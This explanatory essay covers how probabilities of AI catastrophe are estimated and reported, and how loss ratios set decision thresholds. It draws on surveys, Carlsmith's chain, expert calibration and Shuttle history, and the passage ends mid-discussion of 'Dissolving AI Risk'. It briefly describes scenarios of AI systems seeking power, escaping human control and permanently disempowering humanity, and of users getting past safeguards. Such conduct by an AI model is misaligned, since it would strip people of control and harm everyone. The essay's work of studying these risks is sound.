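# Catastrophe probabilities: reporting their uncertainty and setting decision thresholds from losses

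## What a catastrophe probability says and what a decision threshold does

A catastrophe probability is the probability that a specified disaster happens within a stated period, given a stated course of action. Engineers estimate such probabilities for reactor accidents and aircraft failures. In the debate over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), researchers and forecasters now quote them for the end of humanity, often under the nickname "p(doom)". Deciding what to do also requires a decision threshold, which is the probability at which the preferred action changes, for example from releasing a system to holding it back. Analysts estimate the catastrophe probability from evidence about the world and set the threshold by comparing the losses on each side of the decision.

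### Published figures for AI catastrophe

Estimates for AI vary widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of "skeptics" gave 0.1% and a "concerned" group gave 25%, a 250-fold gap. It also cites a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 among superforecasters, people with better than average forecasting records. AI researchers tend to give higher estimates. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them since 2016, ran its fourth round in December 2024, and the commentator Richard Hanania gives its quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9%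 (Roman Yampolskiy).

Such a spread does not by itself show that the forecasters are clueless or that their predictions contain little information about the world, because the forecasters were often answering different questions. The philosopher Carissa Véliz draws both conclusions from it in an interview for The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), and she may turn out to be right.

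Extinction is the narrowest event that catastrophe probabilities refer to. The superforecasters who gave 0.38% for extinction gave 2.1% for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the population, according to the same newspaper. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a wider definition from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which also includes outcomes where people survive but permanently lose control of their future. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a poll of experts in several rounds, with a much lower threshold. An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it caused more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a probability above 10% of reaching that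 level within five years. Even a careful source can be inconsistent about which event it means. Lohn introduces the 0.1% and the 25% as estimates of "existential catastrophe" and later calls the 25% a probability of extinction by 2100.

It is just as easy to misreport the period a probability covers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI developer Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave a deadline but no probability. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, backed him and gave a probability of more than 10% over a longer period, the next decade. The Irish Times then reported a more than 10% chance that everyone dies before the next football World Cup, which is in 2030. It seems to have combined Hubinger's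 probability with Coxon's deadline. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, and a 10% chance over four years is about 2.6% a year.

Some figures have no deadline. The AI Impacts wording contains none, and Irving says only that actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's remedy, which is to tie a forecast to an objective measure, set a date and wait. Harford adds, reasonably, that waiting is not a fully satisfactory test of a forecast that everyone will die.

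Forecasters leave the assumed policy unstated more often than any other part of a forecast. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put extinction at 70% within three years, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that his figure assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. A forecaster who leaves the condition out may be assuming the opposite. A commenter on Hanania's post made this point about the optimists, some of whom may give low numbers because they expect governments to ban or curb the technology. Citing such a number against regulation would be circular. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience the AI Impacts question with an added parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", and the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among researchers in 2023. It is impossible to say how much of that gap the added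 word explains, because the audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked one panel of experts about the same event under different conditions, which allows a cleaner comparison. The event was an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's probabilities:

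| Progress in AI up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The highest cell is 125 times the lowest. That is half the ratio between the concerned group and the skeptics, but it arises within one panel, where only the period and the scenario differ. The same panel's median probability was 62% for a much smaller event, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

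The main figures look less like rival measurements of one quantity once their terms stand beside them:

| Estimate | Event | Period | Policy or scenario named | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics and concerned group (Lohn) | Existential catastrophe, elsewhere "extinction" | By 2100 | None | 0.1% and 25% |
| Superforecasters (Lohn) | Extinction | By 2100 | None | 0.38% (median) |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 (Hanania) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | 1%, 10%, 25% (quartiles) |
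| Irving | Everyone dies | None | None | About 50% |
| Hubinger (Los Angeles Times) | Extinction | Next decade | None | Over 10% |
| Williams (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*) | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Most of the 250-fold gap between the skeptics and the concerned group is presumably disagreement about the world rather than about definitions, since both groups took part in one study of one risk. The AI Impacts respondents also disagree widely in answer to a single question, though the question set no deadline, so each had to assume a time period. Phrasing has some effect too. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in the 2023 round, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording of the question.

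Repeating a figure does not make it more reliable either. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the December 2024 round, gives a response rate of 10% and notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models also answered about 10% when given the AI Impacts question. The paper warns that these answers are not independent judgments and likely echo published expert polls.

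### Frequency, belief and ignorance

A probability can be either a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is the share of cases in which something happens. An insurer who puts a driver's yearly accident risk at 3% relies on records of many similar drivers and can check the figure against next year's accidents. A degree of belief is how strongly a person expects something, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it can be about an event that has never occurred. Estimates of extinction from AI are degrees of belief. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that such numbers seem as authoritative as frequencies even though, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast people meet, they do not come from a validated model or method. *The AI Risk Spectrum* grants that nobody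 has access to an objective probability here but still regards expert estimates as important inputs for policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about where the numbers come from. It is less clear whether policy should therefore ignore them. Someone who declines to state a probability must still choose whether to release or delay, and anyone who releases is acting as if the probability were low enough to justify it.

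A second distinction concerns the source of the uncertainty. Lohn illustrates it with a six-sided die of which an observer has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Uncertainty about which face will land on top is chance uncertainty (risk analysts call it aleatory), and it remains however well the observer knows the die. Uncertainty about what the three hidden faces show is knowledge uncertainty (epistemic), and turning the die over would remove it. The observer can be sure only that the probability of a star is between 1/6, if no hidden face has one, and 4/6, if all three do. A reasonable single estimate, based on the faces already seen, is 1/3. Lohn judges that knowledge uncertainty is by far the larger part of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe.

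The 1/3 is a headline probability, the single number by which people quote an estimate. The range from 1/6 to 4/6 is an interval, and in this case it is certain to contain the true value. More often, an uncertainty interval comes with a stated degree of confidence or belief, such as 90%. A headline number without its interval can mislead even when its author is candid. Irving writes that he does not mean his 50% to be precise. By his account, as reported in Главред's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, he settled some years ago on a range of 10% to 90%, could not narrow it, and decided that the honest course was to take the average. The 10% that circulates among AI developers may be similarly uncertain. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), that figure can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty.

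### From a probability to an action

Turning a probability into a decision requires a loss function, a table or formula that gives the loss from each action in each possible state of the world. An action's expected loss is the sum of its losses in each state, each multiplied by that state's probability. The mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons this way in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) when he considers whether mathematicians should work on AI safety. He calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% saves more than eight million lives in expectation, since the world's population is above eight billion.

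Suppose a developer can release a new model now or delay it. Delay causes a loss of 1 unit, and a catastrophe causes a loss of 2,000 units. The loss ratio, which is the loss from a catastrophe divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, is therefore 2,000. Suppose also that delay removes the risk entirely. This assumption favors delay, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Action | Loss if the release would be harmless | Loss if the release would cause a catastrophe |
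|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 2,000 |
| Delay | 1 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that releasing the model causes the catastrophe, the expected loss of release is 2,000 × *p*, and the expected loss of delay is 1 for any *p*. Release is better only if *p* is below 1/2,000, or 0.05%. This is the developer's decision threshold, and it depends only on the two losses, not on evidence about the model.

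A large disagreement about probability can therefore make no difference to the decision. Another of Hanania's readers argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, which is true whenever the threshold is well below both. But even a small disagreement matters a great deal if the threshold falls between the two estimates, as it would if one colleague said 0.04% and another said 0.06%. The developer can't use the published figures directly in its calculation, because they cover the whole course of AI development, often over decades, and the developer needs the probability for one release.

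Suppose the developer has two models of how the world works and cannot tell which is correct. The developer gives 90% credence to the first, in which the release has a 0.001% probability of causing a catastrophe, and 10% to the second, in which that probability is 1%. The uncertainty about which model is correct is knowledge uncertainty. Within each model, whether the catastrophe happens is a matter of chance.

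Either action can now be a mistake. If the second model is correct, releasing would be a miss, which means going ahead when the danger is real. Its expected loss would be 20 units, compared with 1 for delaying. If the first model is correct, delaying would be a false alarm, with a loss of 1 unit compared with an expected loss of only 0.02 for releasing. The false alarm is nine times as likely as the miss, but the miss adds about nineteen times as much expected loss.

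The developer's median catastrophe probability is 0.001%, because well over half of its credence is on that value. The mean is 0.9 × 0.001% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.101%. Portfolio gives a similar gap for the AI Impacts survey, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, although that spread is between people and this one is within a single developer's beliefs. Both the median and the mean correctly summarize the developer's beliefs, but they lead to different decisions. The median is a fiftieth of the threshold, so a developer who uses it will release. However, expected loss depends on the mean, because the loss from release rises in proportion to the probability. The mean is about twice the threshold, so the developer should delay.

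## How an estimate is assembled and which of its inputs have been tested

The developer in the running example had two models of the world, one in which a release has a 0.001% probability of causing a catastrophe and one in which the probability is 1%. Analysts arrive at numbers like these mainly by multiplying probabilities along a chain of events, asking experts, or extrapolating from near misses and smaller accidents. Many estimates combine all three methods. An estimate deserves more trust when more of its inputs have been validated, meaning that somebody has checked their past values or predictions against outcomes.

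### Multiplying along a chain of events

An event tree starts with an initiating event, such as a burst cooling pipe in a nuclear reactor, and branches wherever a safety system or an operator can succeed or fail. Each branch has a probability that is conditional on everything before it on the path, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole path. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, date the first large-scale use of both to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study.

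Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, that emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, and that the containment building then fails 1 time in 10. Multiplying these gives one escape of radiation by this path per million reactor-years. Nobody could measure that rate directly, but pumps and valves are common and operators test them often, so engineers can count the failures and use them to estimate it. The method goes wrong if one fire can disable both the cooling and the containment, or if the accident takes a path that nobody included in the analysis.

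Jackson and colleagues think the method fits AI poorly without significant adaptation, because it assumes that analysts can specify most failures in advance. Researchers at SaferAI tried to adapt it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds at every step, and the damage from a success. They first estimate these factors for attackers who use little or no AI, then ask experts how much a given AI benchmark score should raise each one. Records of past cyberattacks can inform the first set of estimates. The increases from AI are much harder to check, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI systems.

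The best-known chain for AI catastrophe has no component data at all. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would gain them | 65% | 65% |
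| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than systems that do not avoid it but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
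| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and in May 2022 raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. All six inputs are his own degrees of belief. We can test some of them well before 2070 by observing whether companies build such systems and whether a trillion dollars of damage occurs. Narrower claims are easier to test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the premises as claims of this kind, for example that some AI systems will be aware of whether they are in training or in deployment. No past case bears directly on the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the loss of all human power. Whether that loss would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on values, so evidence alone cannot settle it.

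Eliezer Yudkowsky also criticizes the form of the argument in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, warning that almost any event looks unlikely once it is divided into enough stages. In his example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages in August 2015 that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 2% chance. Trump won it. Six stages with a 50% chance each would give 1.6%. Trump's nomination alone does not refute a 2% forecast, but dividing an event into stages can make the estimate too low, because people hesitate to assign a probability like 98% to any single stage and find it hard to imagine how much surviving the early stages should raise their expectations for the later ones.

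Carlsmith anticipated this and recast the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He admits that the check is weak because he was already used to the longer version. He adds that compressing an argument can hide how many things have to go wrong.

Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, calls the 5% much too low. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes his model of the risk as a set of conditions, any one of which is enough for catastrophe. The probability that several conditions all hold can't exceed that of the least likely one, but the probability that at least one holds is no lower than that of the likeliest. Three independent routes to catastrophe at 5% each give a total of 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Carlsmith accepts part of this point, since he treats his product as a lower bound and says he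 would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that violate one of his premises.

### How errors multiply

Every factor in a chain is uncertain, and the uncertainty of the product depends heavily on whether the errors are related. Suppose three factors each have a 90% uncertainty interval that runs from a third of the central value to three times that value, and the uncertainty about each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the interval for the product extends by a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, in each direction. Its top is then about 45 times its bottom. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the factor is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 in each direction, and the top is 729 times the bottom. In general, *n* factors that are each uncertain by a factor of *k* give a product uncertain by a factor of *k*^√*n* if the errors are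 independent and *k*^*n* if they are perfectly correlated.

Conditional probabilities account for one event making the next more likely, but a single mistaken belief can still distort several of the numbers. Someone who underestimates how hard it is to control advanced AI will probably be too optimistic about whether deployed systems will seek power and about whether people can stop them. Carlsmith assigned his premises low and then high probabilities and got results from about 1% to about 40%. Drawing each probability at random from a range gave a narrower spread, but he notes that this procedure misses some correlations.

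Correlation can even reverse the developer's decision. The two models of the world might come from the same three-step chain, with every step ten times as likely in the second model:

| Step | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious user gets past the safeguards | 1% | 10% |
| The AI's help is enough to produce a working weapon | 2% | 20% |
| An attack goes ahead and becomes a catastrophe | 5% | 50% |
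| Product | 0.001% | 1% |

The developer gave 90% credence to the first column and 10% to the second. If an analyst applies those credences to each step separately, treating the three errors as independent, the mean probabilities of the steps are 1.9%, 3.8% and 9.5%. Their product is about 0.007%, a seventh of the 0.05% threshold, so the developer should release. But a single fact might put all three steps in the second column, for instance that the AI is far more capable than it appeared in the tests. If the errors are linked in this way, the estimates for each step stay the same, but the mean of the product is 0.101%, as before, and the developer should delay. The upper end of the 90% interval also rises from 0.01% to 1%.

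### Asking experts

When a step has no record, analysts ask experts. Murray and colleagues have experts estimate each factor as a most likely value with an interval around it, using a version of the Delphi method, in which people estimate, compare answers and revise. A computer then draws a value for each factor at random, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to get a distribution for the result. The simulation includes only the uncertainty that the experts put in, so their intervals must be wide enough for it to support overall claims with high confidence, as Murray and colleagues believe it does.

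The intervals are usually too narrow. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that the truth falls outside people's 90% intervals much more than 10% of the time, and specialists answering questions in their own field are often overconfident too. The effect on a product can be severe. If an expert's 90% intervals run from a third to three times the central value but contain the truth only half the time, then on the same bell-curve assumption they would have to run from about a fifteenth to fifteen times the central value to contain it 90% of the time.

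The risk analyst Roger Cooke devised a way to find out which experts have this problem. Alongside the real questions, each expert answers test questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows but the expert doesn't. For every question, the expert gives a low value, a median and a high value, chosen so that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value and the same chance of being above the high one. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 test questions, on average 1 true answer should fall below the low value, 9 between the low value and the median, 9 between the median and the high value, and 1 above the high value. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from this pattern at least as much as the tested expert did.

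An expert with counts of 1, 9, 8 and 2 scores about 0.83. An expert with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, whose intervals missed 8 times out of 20, scores about 0.006. Cooke multiplies this score by a second one that is higher for narrower intervals, and the product is the expert's weight in the combined estimate. Experts below a chosen calibration cutoff get no weight. The approach works well for the failure rate of a valve, where test questions can closely resemble the real one. Such questions can't be written for human extinction because there are no past cases to base them on.

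The nearest substitute for a track record on catastrophes is catastrophe forecasters' record on ordinary questions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts and had incentives to persuade one another. They included superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. The specialists remained more pessimistic than the superforecasters, most of all about AI in the long run.

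The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public, whose score was about that of the 3rd percentile of participants. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

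The forecasters did especially badly on AI. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions across many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
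| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists, the more worried group, were less surprised on all four AI outcomes. Four related questions are too few to show that they understood AI better or that their extinction forecasts deserve more weight. Both groups also made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they overestimated progress. The median specialist expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across the 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk.

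Even if the correlation had been strong, there would be two good reasons to doubt that accuracy carries over. First, the no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. The same rule gives extinction a probability of zero every year, and it would be right every year until extinction happened. Second, scoring barely distinguishes between small probabilities. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, a forecast of 0.1% for something that does not happen receives a penalty of 0.000001 and a forecast of 1% receives 0.0001. The penalty for one careless answer on an ordinary question far outweighs that gap, though a tenfold difference in probability can easily decide whether the developer releases.

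Feedback may also matter. Karger and colleagues observe that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They suggest that people look for confirming evidence more freely when a bad score is unlikely to embarrass them. That is plausible, but a person could also expect little disruption by 2025 and a disaster by 2100 without contradiction.

### Extrapolating from near misses and smaller failures

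An accident rate equals the rate of near misses multiplied by the probability that a near miss turns into an accident. If a seal shows damage on 1 flight in 10, and 1 damaged seal in 10 burns through, there is 1 loss in 100 flights. Inspectors can count damaged seals, but the chance of a burn-through usually has to be estimated from engineering analysis or judgment, and people can easily be too confident about it.

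The Space Shuttle is a rare case in which a long record later tested such judgments. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the Shuttle Challenger, found that management put the chance of losing a vehicle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had started from smaller failures, counting 121 in nearly 2,900 flights by solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature designs. He allowed that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but considered 1 in 1,000 probably out of reach. NASA officials replied that these were unmanned rockets and that for a manned vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman could not tell whether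 they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Feynman estimated the risk from the main engines in a similar way. They had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those came in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. At 500 seconds per mission, that is 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting the faults that engineers already knew about and had not fixed. The failure counts are validated inputs, but his guess that the engines would keep improving without becoming perfect is a judgment, and he presented it as one.

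NASA officials also had near misses, and they read them as reassurance. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster joints on earlier flights, in one case to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment. The officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, so erosion meant that something was wrong, and nobody knew why it varied from flight to flight. The officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it came from fitting a curve to scattered data, some of which was twice the predicted value. Erosion could therefore be expected to reach twice the prediction at times, even if everything else in the model was correct.

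By its retirement in 2011 the Shuttle had flown 135 times and NASA had lost two vehicles, a rate of about 1 in 67. This comparison slightly favors the engineers' estimate, because the first loss had already happened when Feynman reported it. The 110 flights after Challenger are a fairer test, and they included one loss, Columbia in 2003. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least one loss in 110 flights is 67%. At management's figure of 1 in 100,000, it is 0.11%. NASA changed the boosters after 1986, so the later flights tested a somewhat safer machine than the one the engineers had judged, but the record is still strong evidence against management's figure. It does not show that the engineers' figure was exactly right, since a rate of 1 in 50 or 1 in 200 would fit one loss in 110 flights almost as well.

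Analysts can also extrapolate by size, from accidents that kill hundreds to catastrophes that kill millions. They fit a curve to the observed accidents and extend it beyond the largest. The result depends heavily on the curve's slope. Over five tenfold increases in deaths, the estimated frequency falls by a factor of 243 if each increase makes an event a third as frequent, and by a factor of 3,125 if each makes it a fifth as frequent. The data may not be good enough to tell these slopes apart, and the catastrophes may have different causes from the smaller accidents.

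It is unclear which smaller or similar events an estimate of extinction from AI should start from. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths, because none bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept estimates for asteroid impacts, where a record of past events and well-tested physics together support them. Their objection is strong for extinction but weaker for the developer's question, which concerns one release and a smaller event. For example, Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on how common such attacks can be.

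### Recent attempts for AI

The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark said he had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He compared his work to a calculation made before the first nuclear test in 1945. The physicist Arthur Compton later said he had approved that test after estimating the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark and three of his MIT students want AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control.

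The 90% assumes that somebody has built such a system, so it is not directly comparable with estimates of extinction by a certain date. Escaping control and posing an existential threat are also different events, and the chance of actual extinction could be lower than the chance of either. The comparison with Compton makes the AI calculation look better supported than it is, because physicists in 1945 could draw on laboratory measurements of nuclear reactions, whereas nobody has measured how well people can control a system far more capable than themselves. Tegmark hopes that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules. It might, but agreement would not validate the figure if all the companies relied on the same untested inputs.

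Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, worry that analysts have not even imagined many possible disasters. An estimate based only on past events gives any disaster that has not happened before a probability of zero, which they call the Lucretius problem. They propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each one is. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the cycle would repeat.

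The mathematics comes from insurance. The total loss up to time *t* is *X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_N(*t*), where *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes so far and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate, the expected loss per year is that rate times the average loss. A catastrophe that occurs on average once in 1,000 years, with an average loss of 2,000 units, therefore adds 2 units a year to the estimate. The estimate omits any scenario that nobody has written. Carpenter and colleagues argue from their model that scenario writers and underwriters should work independently. One practical reason is that people who have just written a vivid story may find it too easy to believe. Independent review can also lower an estimate, because an underwriter may find that a frightening scenario needs several implausible steps.

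Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate both the probability and the size of losses from AI, and their precedent is American terrorism insurance. In a 2024 exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, with the time of day and the wind direction specified. Much of the input is reliable because insurers know what they cover in that part of the city. But they had to assume that the bomb had gone off, so they estimated only the size of the loss and not its probability, which is harder to estimate.

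## Whether a probability can itself be uncertain, and which number to use

The developer in the running example gives 90% credence to a catastrophe probability of 0.001% and 10% to one of 1%. These credences look like probabilities of probabilities, and it is not obvious what that would mean. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, points out that once a coin has landed, the probability of heads is either 0 or 1, so no observation can show that 50% was correct beforehand. If a probability is instead a person's state of mind, it is odd for that person to be uncertain about it.

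Pearl argues that people who feel unsure of a probability are really unsure of facts that would change it. Suppose a dishonest gambler has minted a coin. An observer thinks there is an 80% chance that the coin is fair, a 10% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance that it lands heads 40% of the time. The observer's probability of heads is 50%, the same as for an ordinary coin, but a confession from the gambler could change it to 40% or 60%. Henry Kyburg's *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) shows more generally that an ordinary joint distribution can always replace a probability of a probability. The developer's joint distribution covers which model is correct and whether the catastrophe happens.

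### Why a single choice depends only on the mean

Suppose the developer gives credence *w*₁ to a model in which release causes a catastrophe with probability *p*₁, credence *w*₂ to a model with probability *p*₂, and so on. If a catastrophe costs *L*, the expected loss from release is

*w*₁*Lp*₁ + *w*₂*Lp*₂ + … = *L* × (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the mean of the developer's distribution over probabilities. By the law of total probability, this mean is also the developer's probability of a catastrophe. The median and the spread do not appear in the formula, so they do not affect the expected loss. The developer should therefore compare the mean with its decision threshold.

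As before, the mean and the median lead to different choices. The table also includes the geometric mean, which comes from averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. Here it is 0.00001^0.9 × 0.01^0.1, or about 0.00002.

| Summary | Value | Loss from release, if the developer uses this value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.101% | 2.02 units | Delay |
| Geometric mean | 0.002% | 0.04 units | Release |
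| Median | 0.001% | 0.02 units | Release |

A developer who relies on the geometric mean makes the same mistake as one who relies on the median, and loses 2.02 units on average instead of 1. The median does badly because it doesn't depend on how high the probability is in the second model. If that probability were 50% instead of 1%, the median would still be 0.001%, but the expected loss from release would be about 100 units.

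Delaying is reasonable even when there is a 90% chance that the true risk is a fiftieth of the threshold, for the same reason that people buy fire insurance although most of them never have a fire. A developer who was certain that the probability was 0.1009% would also face an expected loss of 2.02 units and should make the same choice. Pearl notes that nobody could distinguish these two developers by how they bet on a single event.

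### When the spread matters

The result assumes that a catastrophe causes the same loss in every model. If the loss were 2,000 units in the first model and 10,000 in the second, the expected loss from release would be about 10 units, but multiplying the mean probability by the mean loss from a catastrophe would give only 2.8.

The choice must also be final. If the developer can run a test before deciding, the spread matters a great deal, because the test may show which model is correct. A developer already certain that the probability is 0.1009% has no competing models to test.

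The mean can also be insufficient when the same risk is taken many times. Suppose an industry makes 1,000 releases that all carry the same risk. If each release independently has a known 0.1009% probability of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 64%. If the developer instead gives a 90% chance that the probability is 0.001% for every release and a 10% chance that it is 1% for every release, the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 11%, because all the releases are probably very safe. The expected number of catastrophes is about one in both cases. The mean is therefore enough if catastrophes can recur and their losses simply add up, but not if the disaster can happen only once, as with extinction.

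Shared risk can also give an insurer that covers all 1,000 releases a reason to prefer the known probability, under which the chance of five or more catastrophes is below 1%. With the uncertain probability, there is a one in ten chance that the second model is correct, in which case the insurer should expect about ten catastrophes and might go bankrupt.

Finally, some people will pay to avoid unknown probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In a thought experiment Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because red and black would both have to be less than 50% likely.

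An ambiguity-averse developer might calculate the expected loss within each model and square it before averaging, which gives the worse model more weight. If its credence in the second model is only 1%, the mean probability is 0.011%, well below the threshold, and release has an expected loss of 0.22 units. But the average of the squared losses is about 4, compared with 1 for delay, so this developer delays. Whether such caution is rational is disputed. Its drawback is that the developer will sometimes give up a release that is better on average by its own estimate.

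### The dispute over *Dissolving AI Risk*

Alex Bates's 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk* argues against relying on the mean. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate each step in a version of Carlsmith's chain, assuming that somebody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI). In each of 5,000 runs, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to argue that we should not be surprised to see no alien civilizations, even if the average estimate of their number is high.

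A chain of this kind tends to produce many low results. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a final step at 100% leaves that unchanged. About half of Bates's simulated products were below 3%, and roughly 5% of them were 50% or more. His headline figure of about 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability. (An event's odds are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen.) The arithmetic mean of the same simulated probabilities is about 9.65%.

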